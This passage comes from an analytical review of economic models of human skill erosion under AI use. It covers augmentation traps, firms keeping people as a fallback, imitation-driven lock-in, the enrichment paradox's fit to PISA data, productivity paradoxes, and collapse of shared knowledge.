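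The dividing point resembles Huang and Vishnoi's tipping line, but Ruth drifted into dependence, whereas the trainee at 0.3 has looked ahead and decided that the years of poor work aren't worth it. A longer horizon would help her, but more information would not. Shortening the horizon by raising the discount rate from 0.10 to 0.12 moves the dividing point from 0.4 to about 0.6. At a discount rate of 0.33, even someone already at full potential ends up dependent.

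Caosun and Aral's plotted example of the split is misleading. It puts the boundary at a skill of 1.67 out of 5, which is where it would be for someone who ignores the future. A person with the discount rate they state would not use the AI at all under those settings. The split can still occur with different numbers, as the example above shows.

### How a manager's short horizon makes a trap

At work, a manager often decides whether employees use AI, either directly or by setting targets that nobody can meet without it, but it is the employees who lose the skill. If the manager expects to leave in three years, most of the skill loss will come after that.

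Caosun and Aral prove that a shorter horizon means more AI use at every level of skill. In their example, with α = 0.8 and β = 1.3, a worker planning a ten-year career would choose a reliance of 0.14 and keep a skill of 0.86. A manager with a three-year tenure would set the worker's reliance at 0.26, and the worker's skill would end at 0.75.

The manager sees good results before leaving. On the same settings, output jumps by 24% when the AI arrives, compared with 15% if the worker had chosen. After three years, output is still about 5% above its original level. It falls below that level about twenty months later, after the manager has left.

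Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for a deployment that leaves the worker worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without AI. They measure this by her output from the day of adoption, discounted at her own rate. In their example, the total without AI is 10. The table extends the example to shorter horizons, and most of its figures are new calculations.

| Manager's horizon | Long-run reliance | Long-run skill | Long-run output | Worker's lifetime total |
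|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (same as the worker's) | 0.14 | 0.861 | 0.99 | 10.25 |
| 3 years | 0.26 | 0.745 | 0.94 | 10.07 |
| 2 years | 0.30 | 0.699 | 0.91 | 9.91 |
| 1 year | 0.37 | 0.633 | 0.86 | 9.57 |

Under a manager with a three-year horizon, the worker loses most of what she could have gained from AI but still comes out slightly ahead. Caosun and Aral's leading example therefore shows conflicting interests but not yet the trap, which begins when the manager's horizon falls to about two and a half years. Even a one-year horizon leaves her only about 4% worse off. The stakes can be much higher near the dividing point between experts and dependents, where a small difference in patience determines whether she ends with full skill or none.

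A worker and a firm that are equally patient can also conflict, because skill may bring her benefits that the firm doesn't share, such as a better chance of another job or the satisfaction of understanding her own field. Caosun and Aral add this as a benefit of ωS a year. In the earlier case with α = 1 and β = 1, if the firm has the same ten-year horizon as the worker, she is in the trap when ω is above one sixth, meaning that a point of skill is worth more than a sixth as much to her outside the job as in it. At exactly one sixth, she would choose to hand over half as much work as the firm requires. Caosun and Aral expect ω to be high for a software engineer in a city with many employers and low in a company town. The engineer in the city has more to lose, but she also has more power to object because she can leave.

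These totals count all her output as her own gain. In practice, the firm may keep much of the gain from the early jump in output, while she still lacks the lost skill when she changes employers. If so, the trap would start at longer horizons than those in the table. The model doesn't include wages, so it can't be used to estimate how much longer.

### Whether people who choose for themselves are safe

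In this model, a worker who chooses how much to rely on AI never falls into the trap. She could have chosen not to rely on it at all, so whatever level she chose must be at least as good for her. This assumes that she has full information and loses nothing by turning down the AI.

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, drop that last assumption. They model a junior researcher who finds it hard to resist quick results. In each period she can take a short project, which gives a payoff of 1 immediately if it succeeds, or a long one, which gives a larger payoff but only in the next period. While she is unskilled, she is less likely to succeed alone than with AI. If she works alone, she can become skilled by the next period and always succeed from then on, but if she uses the AI, she stays unskilled.

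Resisting temptation takes effort, which grows with the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the one she takes. The AI raises the best immediate payoff, so having it available makes every other choice more tiring. Suppose her chance of success is 0.4 alone and 0.8 with AI, success on a long project is worth 2 in today's terms, and the effort subtracts 0.9 times the squared gap from an option's value. Her options while unskilled are then worth the following in a single period.

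| Option | No AI available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project alone | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Long project alone | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Short project with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project with AI | – | 1.02 |

Once skilled, a worker gets 1.10 a period from long projects. If each period counts for 95% of the one before, working alone now to become skilled is worthwhile whether or not AI is available. Without AI, she does the long project, and her average value per period is 1.078. With AI available, she still doesn't use it, but sticking to the long project without it becomes so hard that she does the short one instead, and her average falls to 1.058.

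If she is slightly less patient, so that each period counts for 90% of the one before, she gives the long project to the AI every time and never becomes skilled. This outcome is worth 1.024 to her, compared with 1.056 in a world without AI (both figures are new calculations). She foresees the result and freely chooses it, which puts her in what Caosun and Aral would call the augmentation trap.

The same model can also produce more learning with AI if the value of a long-project success is raised to 5 and the cost of resisting to 5 times the squared gap. Without AI, she now deliberately stays unskilled. A skilled person could have a guaranteed payoff of 1 at any moment, and the cost of resisting it would equal the entire value of the long project. An unskilled person has less to resist, so she can pursue long projects, at a value of 1.2 a period. AI gives her an easy payoff of 0.8 to resist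 even while she is unskilled, so she now does better to become skilled and settle for short projects, with an average value of 0.93. She learns more because of the AI but is worse off, and measuring only her skill would make this look like a success.

How seriously to take this depends on how hard it is to resist temptation. The AI can change which project she prefers to do alone only if each added bit of temptation is harder to resist than the last. If each bit were equally hard to resist, an unused AI would still make her worse off but would not change that preference. Fudenberg and Levine don't measure how hard AI is to resist, but they point to research showing that people have trouble controlling their use of social media. A study by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, cited in *Managing the Human Fallback*, gives some more direct support. It found that learners asked for too much help even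 when they understood the long-term harm.

The model also assumes that a skilled researcher does better without AI and so never chooses to use it. This assumption made sense when AI output was merely passable, but it poorly describes fields where AI now does work that experts can't. In those fields, the reward for becoming skilled would depend on how much expertise adds to the AI's work, which β represents in Caosun and Aral's model.

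### Keeping people as a fallback

None of the choices above accounts for the AI failing. Driverless Waymo cars complete rides alone but call a remote specialist when a road is ambiguous, and many firms also need someone who can take over. *Managing the Human Fallback* examines how much skill a profit-seeking firm will keep in reserve for this. Workers perform worse than the AI when it works, so keeping them involved reduces output today, and the firm does it only for the skill they will have later.

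The model has two periods. In the second, the firm has no future period to plan for, so if its workers can't leave, it gives all the work to the AI and uses people only when the AI breaks down. In the first, the firm decides how much skill it wants each worker to have by the second period and involves her in the work just enough to reach that level. More skill means better work during breakdowns, but the firm has to pay higher wages for it.

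With the settings used in the paper's plot, the AI has a skill of 0.5 and fails 45% of the time in the first period, then has a skill of 0.6 and fails 35% of the time in the second. Solving for the firm's choice gives a target skill of about 0.25. Workers with skill below 0.22 stay fully involved in the work, those between 0.22 and 0.29 stay partly involved, and those above 0.29 are not involved at all. A worker who starts at 0.20 rises to 0.24, while one who starts at 0.40 falls to 0.38.

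In the model, the firm puts its effort into its weakest people. They learn the most from each hour of involvement, and wages rise faster at higher skill levels, so an extra point of skill is cheapest at the bottom. The firm needs only an adequate stand-in for the AI. This may be sensible for routine code. But the model assumes that work during a failure is no harder than usual, so the approach looks more dangerous where a breakdown is also the hardest case, the situation Bainbridge worried about.

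Improvements in the AI affect the firm's investment in skill only if they make the AI fail less often. Higher capability in the second period has no effect, since a worker's skill counts only when the system is down. But if the expected second-period failure rate drops from 35% to 30%, the firm in this example stops investing in anybody, because the target skill falls to 0.08, below what even neglected workers will have. The exact numbers mean little, and few firms would tolerate a system that fails so often, but the example shows that a firm can rationally choose to be less prepared for breakdowns as they become rarer.

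The firm could instead try paying people to stay alert. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why this becomes expensive. An employer can't see how carefully someone checks the AI's work, so pay has to depend on results. When the AI is almost always right, a reviewer who checks nothing gets almost the same results as a careful one, so the firm must offer a very large reward to make checking worth the effort. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and find that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI because it is cheaper to supervise.

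In *Use it or Slowly Lose it*, James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor study a similar problem, in which workers' expertise fades as their organisation uses AI. They find that the most profitable pay for checking doesn't move steadily in one direction as the AI improves. On a Tuck School of Business podcast, Shumsky and Taylor advise managers to test whether staff can still spot errors, not only whether the AI's output is good.

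### When workers can leave

Workers take their skills with them when they change jobs. The usual prediction, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1962, is that firms will therefore invest less in general skills, because another employer may get the benefit. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, this happens when workers care little about how much a job will teach them. A firm then keeps them less involved than it would if they couldn't leave.

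The result can change when workers care how a job affects their skills. Suppose two identical firms pay the same standard wage for each level of skill, as employers with fixed salary bands do. Neither can attract workers with a higher wage, but each can offer a job that builds more skill and so leads to higher pay later. This gives each firm a reason to keep people involved even in the last period, when they are no longer useful as a fallback.

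This reason applies most to workers just below the AI's level. Involving them reduces output only slightly, because they are nearly as good as the AI, and a further point of skill raises their future pay by more than it would a beginner's. So the firm's effort can move from its least skilled workers to its most skilled ones. Higher current wages weaken this effect because they leave the firm less profit on each skilled worker it attracts, and in some cases the workers it favours most are slightly below the top. The paper proves the result only for an upper band of workers, about 73% of those below the AI's level in one calibration. A novice does badly either way, because she gets the firm's attention when she has no other employer to go to and may lose it when the labour market opens up.

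Here too, the effect of AI progress depends on whether the AI becomes more capable or more reliable. In the paper's model, firms keep workers more involved when the AI is more capable, because workers are assumed to learn more from a system that is further ahead of them, which makes the job more attractive. Greater reliability can increase or reduce involvement. In the paper's example, involvement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Most systems that firms rely on fail far less often, so making them more reliable would reduce involvement. The peak results from the assumption that people learn best from a mixture of watching the AI work and coping when it fails. It weakens or disappears if they learn from only one of these.

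Two identical firms may also behave differently. In one example, a firm keeps its workers fully involved while its competitor leaves everything to the AI and later hires from the same pool of trained people. The competitor earns 7.73 per worker, and the firm that did the training earns 7.47. The example depends on an AI that fails 72% of the time at first, so it shows only that such a split is possible. The competitor's advantage comes from skill it did not pay for, and would disappear if the other firm also stopped training its workers.

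## How imitation can lock a group into relying on AI

Many people start using AI because they see it working for a colleague, but in the models so far, workers compare their own results with the AI's or a manager decides for them. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a group whose members copy one another. He finds that the group may become locked in, relying on AI long after the advantage that first attracted people has gone.

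### Copying colleagues who earn more

Suppose each analyst in an office works either entirely alone or entirely with AI. An analyst who works alone earns an amount equal to her independent skill, S, which ranges from 0 to 1. One who uses AI earns b, whatever her skill. Her skill grows at the rate l(1−S) while she works alone and shrinks at the rate fS while she uses AI, where l is the speed of relearning and f is the speed of erosion. Both speeds are 0.2 in Lambiotte's default case.

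On average once per unit of time, each analyst looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, she switches with a probability of

½ + 0.4 × (colleague's earnings − her own earnings)

So she switches half the time if she and her colleague earn the same, and 70% of the time if the colleague earns 0.5 more. Lambiotte suggests treating the time unit as a week, so skills would take about five weeks to adjust.

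An AI user who copies an expert adopts the expert's way of working but not the expert's skill. The user goes back to relying on their own skill, which may be worth almost nothing.

### Why it is harder to go back than to start

Suppose everyone works alone with a skill of 1, and one analyst tries AI. She earns b while the others earn 1, so AI use spreads only if

b > 1

In other words, a group of experts adopts AI only if AI work pays better than expert work.

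Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that they have no skill left, and one analyst goes back to working alone. After t weeks her skill is 1 − e^(−lt). She earns little at first, so she is likely to give up, and few colleagues copy her. If she keeps going, colleagues become more likely to copy her, but each one who does also starts with no skill. The group returns to independent work only if each person who goes back to working alone wins over more than one colleague, on average, before giving up.

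At skill S, she gives up at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.8(b−S) and wins over colleagues at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.8(S−b). Write M for her average skill over the time she works alone. Since she gives up once, the expected number of colleagues she wins over is

[1 + 0.8(M−b)] / [1 + 0.8(b−M)]

This is more than 1 only if M > b. M depends on b, because she gives up sooner when AI is more rewarding. The table shows some values for the default case, calculated from Lambiotte's formula.

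| AI work pays (b) | Returner's average skill (M) | Colleagues won over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

A group that took up AI when b rose above 1 goes back to working without it only when b falls below about 0.32. Between those values, both all-expert and all-AI groups stay as they are. To check this, Lambiotte simulated 20 unskilled people giving up AI among 10,000 AI users. Their chance of bringing the group back fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

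If skill didn't erode, both thresholds would be 1. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) has a similar result for financial markets, where the gap between the tipping point and the recovery point appears only if traders lose their own judgment by relying on AI.

In economics, a switching cost is what someone loses by changing from one product to another. It usually comes from money already spent on equipment or training. In Lambiotte's model, adopting AI costs nothing, but people who stop using it earn little while they relearn. This cost grows the longer they have used AI.

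With the default settings, this cost is small for anyone who looks ahead. At b = 0.6, a returner with no skill earns more than the AI users after less than five weeks, and eventually earns 1. The group stays dependent because people react to this week's earnings. If returners gave up at a constant rate whatever they earned, the return threshold would simplify to

b = l/(l + ½)

which is 0.29 for l = 0.2. This has the same form as Caosun and Aral's adoption threshold, lS̄/(δ+l), with ½ in place of the discount rate. The group therefore behaves like one extremely impatient person, who discounts the future at a rate of 0.5 a week. Someone with a ten-year horizon would go back to working alone at any b below about 0.99. But if l were 0.2 a year instead of 0.2 a week, even she would go back only below 0.67. Lock-in is therefore more plausible for skills that take years to rebuild. (These comparisons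 are new calculations, and Lambiotte leaves forward-looking decisions to future work.)

### Relearning and erosion have different effects

The speed of erosion affects neither threshold, because the experts have not lost any skill yet and the returner has already lost all of hers. But doubling the speed of relearning from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so a dependent group can return to working without AI while using AI is still fairly rewarding.

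The faster skills erode, the smaller the share of AI users needed to tip a mixed group into dependence. At b = 0.6, a group whose skills have settled tips once more than 71% of its members use AI if the erosion speed is 0.1. The threshold falls to 59% at a speed of 0.2 and 48% at 0.4.

This division of roles is less clear-cut if the group adopted AI only recently, because returners still have some skill. How much they have depends on how fast skill erodes. The result also assumes that experts gain no more from AI than novices do. In a version of the model where each extra point of skill adds 0.4 to what a person earns with AI, the range of b with two stable outcomes is about a fifth as wide.

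### Groups with the same averages can end up in opposite states

Suppose an office has 1,000 analysts, of whom 700 use AI and 300 work alone. Six hundred of the analysts are experts with a skill of 1, the other 400 have no skill, and AI work yields a payoff of 0.6. The whole office goes back to independent work if 270 of the 300 people working alone are experts, but everyone ends up using AI if only 90 are. The dividing point is about 200 experts. This example applies the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to simulations of 5,000 people.

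Colleagues decide whom to copy by what they see people earn, and an AI user earns 0.6 whether or not she is an expert. Her skill therefore influences nobody until she goes back to working alone, and by then she has lost some of it. Lambiotte estimates that a point of skill counts about three times as much if the person who has it works alone.

When 70% of people used AI at the start, the group's average skill correctly predicted the outcome of 86% of the simulations. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 71% of the time. Equations that tracked the average skill of each group, and the spread of skill among people working alone, were right 97% of the time. The spread matters because the least skilled people switch to AI first, which raises the average skill of those still working alone. An employer who knew only how many staff used AI and the average score of all staff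 on an unaided test could therefore miss the warning signs, and the scores of those still working alone would be more useful.

### How a temporary advantage can have lasting effects

To study temporary changes in b, Lambiotte has people choose a way of working at random in 2% of their reviews, so there is always somebody to copy. This makes both states easier to leave and shrinks the range with two stable outcomes from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

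In one simulation, a group starts out mostly working alone at b = 0.6. Then b rises to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and later returns to 0.6. A group counts as staying with AI if more than half its members still use it 400 units of time later. Of 20 simulated groups, none stays with AI after a boost of 15 units, 30% do after 16, and all do after 17. If a unit is a week, a four-month discount leaves most members relying on AI more than seven years later, although they would earn more as experts.

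The critical length of the boost depends on how fast skills erode, falling from about 37 units at an erosion speed of 0.05 to 11 at 0.8. It also depends on how quickly AI use spreads. When people experiment at only 0.5% of their reviews, the boost has to last about 24 units. The cut-off is probably sharp partly because of the size of the groups and because everyone in them follows the same rules. Lambiotte has not calibrated any of these figures to data.

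In this model, lock-in is harmful only if b falls back below 1. AI systems have been getting better, so a price rise or a loss of access seems more likely to cause this than a decline in quality.

### When AI work becomes too common

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, by Giacomo Frigerio and colleagues, describes a closely related model posted a month before Lambiotte's. It includes crowding, meaning that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work. If x is the share of people using AI, the payoff from using it becomes b − cx, where c is the strength of crowding. Skill loss pushes people towards AI, while crowding pushes them away. If crowding is stronger, the group settles into a stable mixture of users and non-users instead of going to one extreme.

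When everyone in the model has the group's average skill, there are two stable outcomes for b between 0.33 and 0.92. When each person has their own skill, and skills adjust about as fast as people change their habits, that range shrinks to 0.79 to 0.96. People who work alone stay in practice, so their earnings fall less than the group average suggests. Models that track only average skill can therefore overstate lock-in.

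When people stick to their habits more firmly, lock-in weakens, but the group divides more sharply into experts and people who depend on AI. Frigerio and colleagues measure this by multiplying how long habits persist by 0.69 and dividing by the half-life of an unused skill. When this ratio is 1, the skill gap between the two groups is half its maximum. With Krakauer's half-life of 48 days for cognitive skills, the ratio would be 1 if habits persisted for about ten weeks.

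Making AI output more varied reduces crowding, which makes AI work more valuable but can also remove a reason to stop using it. When the team lowered c from 0.25 to 0.10, the return threshold fell from 0.79 to 0.65, while the adoption threshold hardly moved. People who keep some skill however long they use AI are easier to bring back to working without it, and if they keep enough, there is only one stable outcome.

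Krakauer also finds two stable outcomes in a population game, and *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026) finds tipping points using equations like those for epidemics. This agreement is only weak evidence that lock-in happens in real groups, because all these models assume that reliance reinforces itself.

### The enrichment paradox and its 0.85 threshold

*The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, goes further than Lambiotte by comparing a model with data. In its equation for skill, learning depends on how much skill a person already has:

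dS/dt = l(S + 0.01)(1−S)(1−p) − fSp

Reliance on AI (p) rises when the AI is better than the person and when other people rely on it. Someone with almost no skill learns very slowly at first. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that had delegated its work to AI for a decade would need centuries to recover its skills.

The paper's equation doesn't support this. The paper states that with l = 0.05, going from no skill to half of full skill without AI would take about 2,000 units of time, but solving the equation gives about 92. The larger figure is how long it would take to reach full skill if learning never sped up, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill grows. With the paper's forgetting rate of 0.03, a person who relies fully on AI would lose 94% of her skill in the same 92 units, so recovery takes about as long as the loss.

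The paper's best-known figure is a critical AI skill of 0.85, above which human skill collapses. It comes from simulations of 100 people who begin with a skill of about 0.8 and a reliance of about 0.1. But in the underlying equations, full skill without AI remains stable for any AI skill below 1. According to the supplement, people who begin at a skill of 0.95 and a reliance of 0.02 stay near full skill up to that limit. The 0.85 threshold therefore depends partly on where people start, as the individual tipping line does.

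Park and colleagues place real AI systems on this scale by dividing their benchmark scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 gets 0.86, just above the threshold. But doing 86% as well as an expert on an exam does not mean a system has a skill of 0.86 as the equations define it. The ratio is also capped at 1, so it cannot represent AI that is better than the experts.

### What the fit to data can establish

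The paper derives forgetting rates from four sets of results, on students, colonoscopists, satellite navigation users and pilots. Each rate comes from one decline over one period. For example, a 17% fall over four sessions gives −ln(0.83)/4, or 0.047 per session. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so these fits cannot test the model, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

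The figures for the four declines also measure different things. The students' 17% is the gap between them and a group without AI, so it may not be a loss of skill they once had. Of the pilots, 38% failed a task, and the paper treats this as a 38% loss of skill. The navigation figure is inferred from a correlation, which doesn't by itself give the size of a decline.

The larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. But Park and colleagues fit only the equation for skill, using internet adoption in place of reliance. They leave out the equation for reliance, which contains the AI's skill and the feedback, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for a threshold. The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so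 they contain almost nothing about generative AI.

The high percentage is less impressive than it looks, because a model that starts each country at the right level could account for most of the variation even if it got the trends wrong. Countries differ from one another much more than their scores change over time. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the highest- and lowest-scoring OECD countries were 145 points apart in mathematics, while the OECD average fell by only 28 points between 2003 and 2022.

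The skill equation needs a starting level for each country, which none of the three parameters provides. If Park and colleagues took these levels from the first scores, their comparison with other models is unfair. They compare the models by BIC, which penalises each extra parameter; lower is better. Their model scores 521, against 547 and 541 for two competitors that were penalised for separate country levels. Counting 15 starting levels as parameters would raise 521 to about 590, making their model the worst of the three.

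Newer results provide a small test of the fitted equation. If its forgetting rate of 0.004 is per year, even complete reliance could lower the 2022 average of 472 by only about 6 points in three years. The average fell 9 points by 2025. Chatbots might explain the difference, since 46% of students in OECD countries use them at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Measurement errors or other changes in schools might also explain it.

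The predictions about preserving skill don't use the fitted rates either. The simulations set learning at 0.05 and forgetting at 0.03, while the PISA fit gives 0.013 and 0.004. With an AI skill of 0.9, making people do 20% of their work unaided raises their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more skill, but people who started at about 0.8 have still lost more than 60% of their skill. Keeping them above 0.5 takes 40% unaided work.

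If the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, final skill rises from 0.127 to 0.346. The equations already include a benefit from practice, so only the size of the increase is a result, and it depends on rates that nobody has measured for this kind of work.

A simple curve with few parameters can fit the data well even if the proposed mechanism is wrong, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Many other things also changed during the years when internet use rose. Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" and say that the evidence does not yet support their model's structural predictions.

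Frigerio and colleagues propose a more direct test of how skill and AI use are related, which needs only one round of unaided tests. Suppose AI use and skills in a group have settled, unused skill fades to zero, and a share x of the group uses AI. The variance in skill across the group should then equal x(1−x) times the difference in average skill between people working alone and AI users. If half the group uses AI and the difference is 0.5, the variance should be 0.125. The calculation assumes that people differ only in how much they have practised, so researchers would first have to allow for differences in talent and training.

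## Effects on output, shared knowledge and careers across an economy

A workforce can lose skill without producing less, because AI also helps people at each skill level produce more. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) work out when the loss of skill lowers total output more than AI's help raises it.

### Why better AI can lower average output

In the simplest version of the model, a worker's output depends on the sum of her skill, the AI's contribution (A) and her effort. Each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before, so she stops adding effort once the extra output isn't worth it. When the AI contributes more, she puts in less effort, and her output stays the same or rises.

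Workers also learn through effort, so they move up skill levels faster when they put in more of it, and they slip back at a fixed rate as skill decays. Because better AI reduces effort, it leaves more people at the lower levels in the long run. The result is a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

Whether average output falls depends on two percentages. Write r for the rate at which novices become experts and L for the experts' lead in output. A small improvement in AI lowers r, because novices make less effort, and raises L. With two skill levels, average output falls over some range of A if

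(percentage fall in r) > (percentage rise in L)

at the point where novices stop making any effort, and if skill also decays fast enough.

A skill that hardly ever fades needs little upkeep, so almost everyone eventually becomes an expert, and slower learning only delays this. When a skill fades quickly, though, the number of experts depends on a steady supply of newly trained ones, which AI reduces. Aouad and colleagues expect this problem more in new and advanced skills, such as using a programming library someone has just learned, than in foundational ones.

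The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Novices have a skill of 0 and experts a skill of 20. A worker's total input is the sum of skill, effort and AI assistance (A). Each unit of input adds 1 to output until input reaches 10, and each further unit adds 0.5. Each unit of effort lowers the worker's payoff by 0.7, so workers add no effort once input reaches 10. A novice therefore supplies 10 − A units of effort and produces 10. An expert's skill already exceeds 10, so she makes no effort and produces 15 + A/2. Novices become experts at a yearly rate of 0.05 plus 0.025 for each unit of effort. Experts become novices again at a rate of 0.3 if the skill fades fast and 0.005 if it fades slowly.

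| AI's contribution (A) | Novice's output | Expert's output | Experts, fast-fading skill | Average output, fast-fading skill | Average output, slow-fading skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 50% | 12.5 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 45% | 12.7 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 17 | 40% | 12.8 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 18 | 33% | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| 8 | 10 | 19 | 25% | 12.3 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 14% | 11.4 | 19.1 |

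With the fast-fading skill, average output rises slightly and then drops below its starting point, although neither novices nor experts produce less. Near A = 10, one more unit of AI cuts the rate of becoming an expert by about 50% and increases the experts' lead by only about 5%. The percentages are the same for the slow-fading skill, but too few experts lose their expertise for the slower training to matter.

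Beyond A = 10, novices have no effort left to withdraw. Average output starts rising again and passes its earlier peak when A reaches about 12.7. Aouad and colleagues prove that this pattern of rise, fall and rise holds in general for two skill levels under their conditions. The damage therefore occurs in a middle range, where AI can replace a novice's effort but cannot make up for the missing experts.

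The workers in the example might not mind, because the average worker's output, after a deduction for effort, rises at every step, from 9.0 without AI to 11.4 at A = 10. Novices get the same result for less work. With other settings this measure can fall too, and Aouad and colleagues find that output can decline even when workers take their future skill into account. They also prove that some choices of formulas make the decline arbitrarily large, which is a reason not to give much weight to its size in any single example.

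AI that sometimes fails can reduce output even if nobody loses skill. Suppose a worker can produce 1 unit unaided, and she does extra work only if it adds more than 0.3 units to average output per unit of work. The AI works 80% of the time, and she has to decide how much to do before she knows whether it has worked. If the AI can do half the job, she does the other half, and average output is 0.9. If it can do the whole job, she does nothing, and average output is 0.8. Output is lower with the more capable AI because it fails just as often, and she has done none of the work when it does.

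This loss disappears if the person using AI can spot a failure in time and make up for it. In the fullest version of the model, skilled people are better at this, so they continue to make an effort where it is needed and keep their skill. Novices can't tell good output from bad and stop trying. The population can then split into a high-skill group and a low-skill group, with few people in between.

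### How less learning can erode shared knowledge

The effects described so far harm only the worker who learns less and her employer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) adds an effect on everyone else. In its example, a programmer tracks down a rare bug, and her main reward is that her own system works again. If she also explains the fix on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, most of the benefit goes to strangers.

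In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Studying a problem produces both. A person who studies benefits from what she learns about her own case, but she adds too little to general knowledge to notice the benefit. When AI gives her advice about her own case, she studies less, and everyone has less general knowledge as a result.

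Write K for the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the current state of the world. The next generation inherits K′, where

1/K′ = 1/(K + gE) + d

E is the total effort people put into learning, g is how much each unit of effort adds to the stock of knowledge, K, and d is how quickly old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. Without new effort, K shrinks every generation.

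Whether shared knowledge, K, can shrink to nothing depends on how strongly people react when learning becomes less rewarding. Let ε be the percentage by which they cut their effort when the reward for extra effort falls by 1%. When K is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to K², while the effort people choose is proportional to K^(ε/2), so the dividing line is ε = 4. If K falls by half, for example, the effort needed falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, people cut their effort only to a half, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, they cut it to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

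The accuracy of the AI's advice determines what happens on either side of this line.

- If ε is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock of knowledge, but some always survives.
- If ε is above 4 and the AI is below a critical accuracy, knowledge survives only if it starts above a tipping point, which rises as the AI becomes more accurate.
- If ε is above 4 and the AI exceeds the critical accuracy, knowledge disappears wherever it started. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

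Nobody has measured ε for learning alongside AI, an objection that *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) also raises. The dividing line of 4 depends partly on the model's formula for the value of knowledge, in which the reward for effort rises with the square root of K when K is small. If the reward rose in direct proportion to K, the dividing line would be 2, by this report's own calculation. Professions with compulsory training are probably safer, because their members can't cut their learning by much. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from MIT's Stone Center, says that AI erodes knowledge in such professions but doesn't eliminate it.

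#### Why the best AI advice may not be the most accurate

Acemoglu and colleagues also ask how accurate the AI should be to make people as well off as possible in the long run. Under a mild condition on what people already know about their own cases, welfare rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls. Once advice is good, further improvements add little, while general knowledge becomes scarcer, so each further loss of it does more harm.

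The best accuracy may be close to the critical one. As a community grows and shares knowledge more widely, the ratio of the best accuracy to the critical accuracy approaches ε/(1+ε). This limit is about 86% when ε is 6, and it is above 80% whenever collapse is possible. A regulator aiming for the best accuracy would therefore have little room for error, and nobody knows the value of ε. Improving how people share what they learn is safer, since in the model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

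General knowledge collapses completely in the model because of two strong assumptions: advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge, and the AI supplies no general knowledge of its own. Real systems don't fully separate case-specific advice from general knowledge. An AI that recommends a treatment has already drawn on general medicine, and a patient can benefit from the recommendation without understanding it. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention protein design as a field where AI has advanced scientific knowledge. When they let AI generate some general knowledge in the model, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but accurate advice still erodes it unless AI can fully replace human learning.

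In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model chooses once how much to learn and is then replaced, with no older people living alongside the young. Robbins argues that adding them would change the results on stability. The objection seems fair regarding how fast any collapse would happen, because people who learned before AI remain in most workplaces for decades. It is less clear that they would prevent a collapse, since they too could start relying on the AI.

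### When AI runs short of new human data

The AI in that model is equally accurate whatever people do, but in *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026), the AI's accuracy depends on its users. Workers try to match a target that keeps changing, such as the best business strategy under current market conditions, and the AI predicts the target from a record of everyone's past actions.

People who use their own judgment add new information to this record, while those who follow the AI mostly repeat what the record already contains. With Cai's settings, a beginner who works alone contributes about 750 times as much new information as one who hands everything over to the AI (a new calculation, using the data quality the model reaches when all entrants are beginners). But her share of the record is tiny either way, so she has no reason to consider it when deciding how much to use the AI. Because everyone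 reasons this way, the AI gets worse for all of them.

As in Caosun and Aral's model, the workers in Cai's model look ahead, and the least skilled use AI most because they gain most from it. Workers below a certain skill level end up in a trap where they use AI for everything, while those above that level become experts. The distribution of skill therefore has two peaks, one in the trap and one at expert level.

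Cai compares this outcome with the choices of a planner, an imagined authority that sets each worker's AI use and takes the shared record into account. The table shows the long-run averages when new workers arrive with a range of skills and when they all arrive as beginners.

| | Before AI | Range of entrants, own choice | Range of entrants, planner | Beginners only, own choice | Beginners only, planner |
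|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to AI | 0 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Average skill | about 25.5 | 20.3 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Quality of the shared record | 34.5 | 22.6 | 28.8 | 18.1 | 27.4 |

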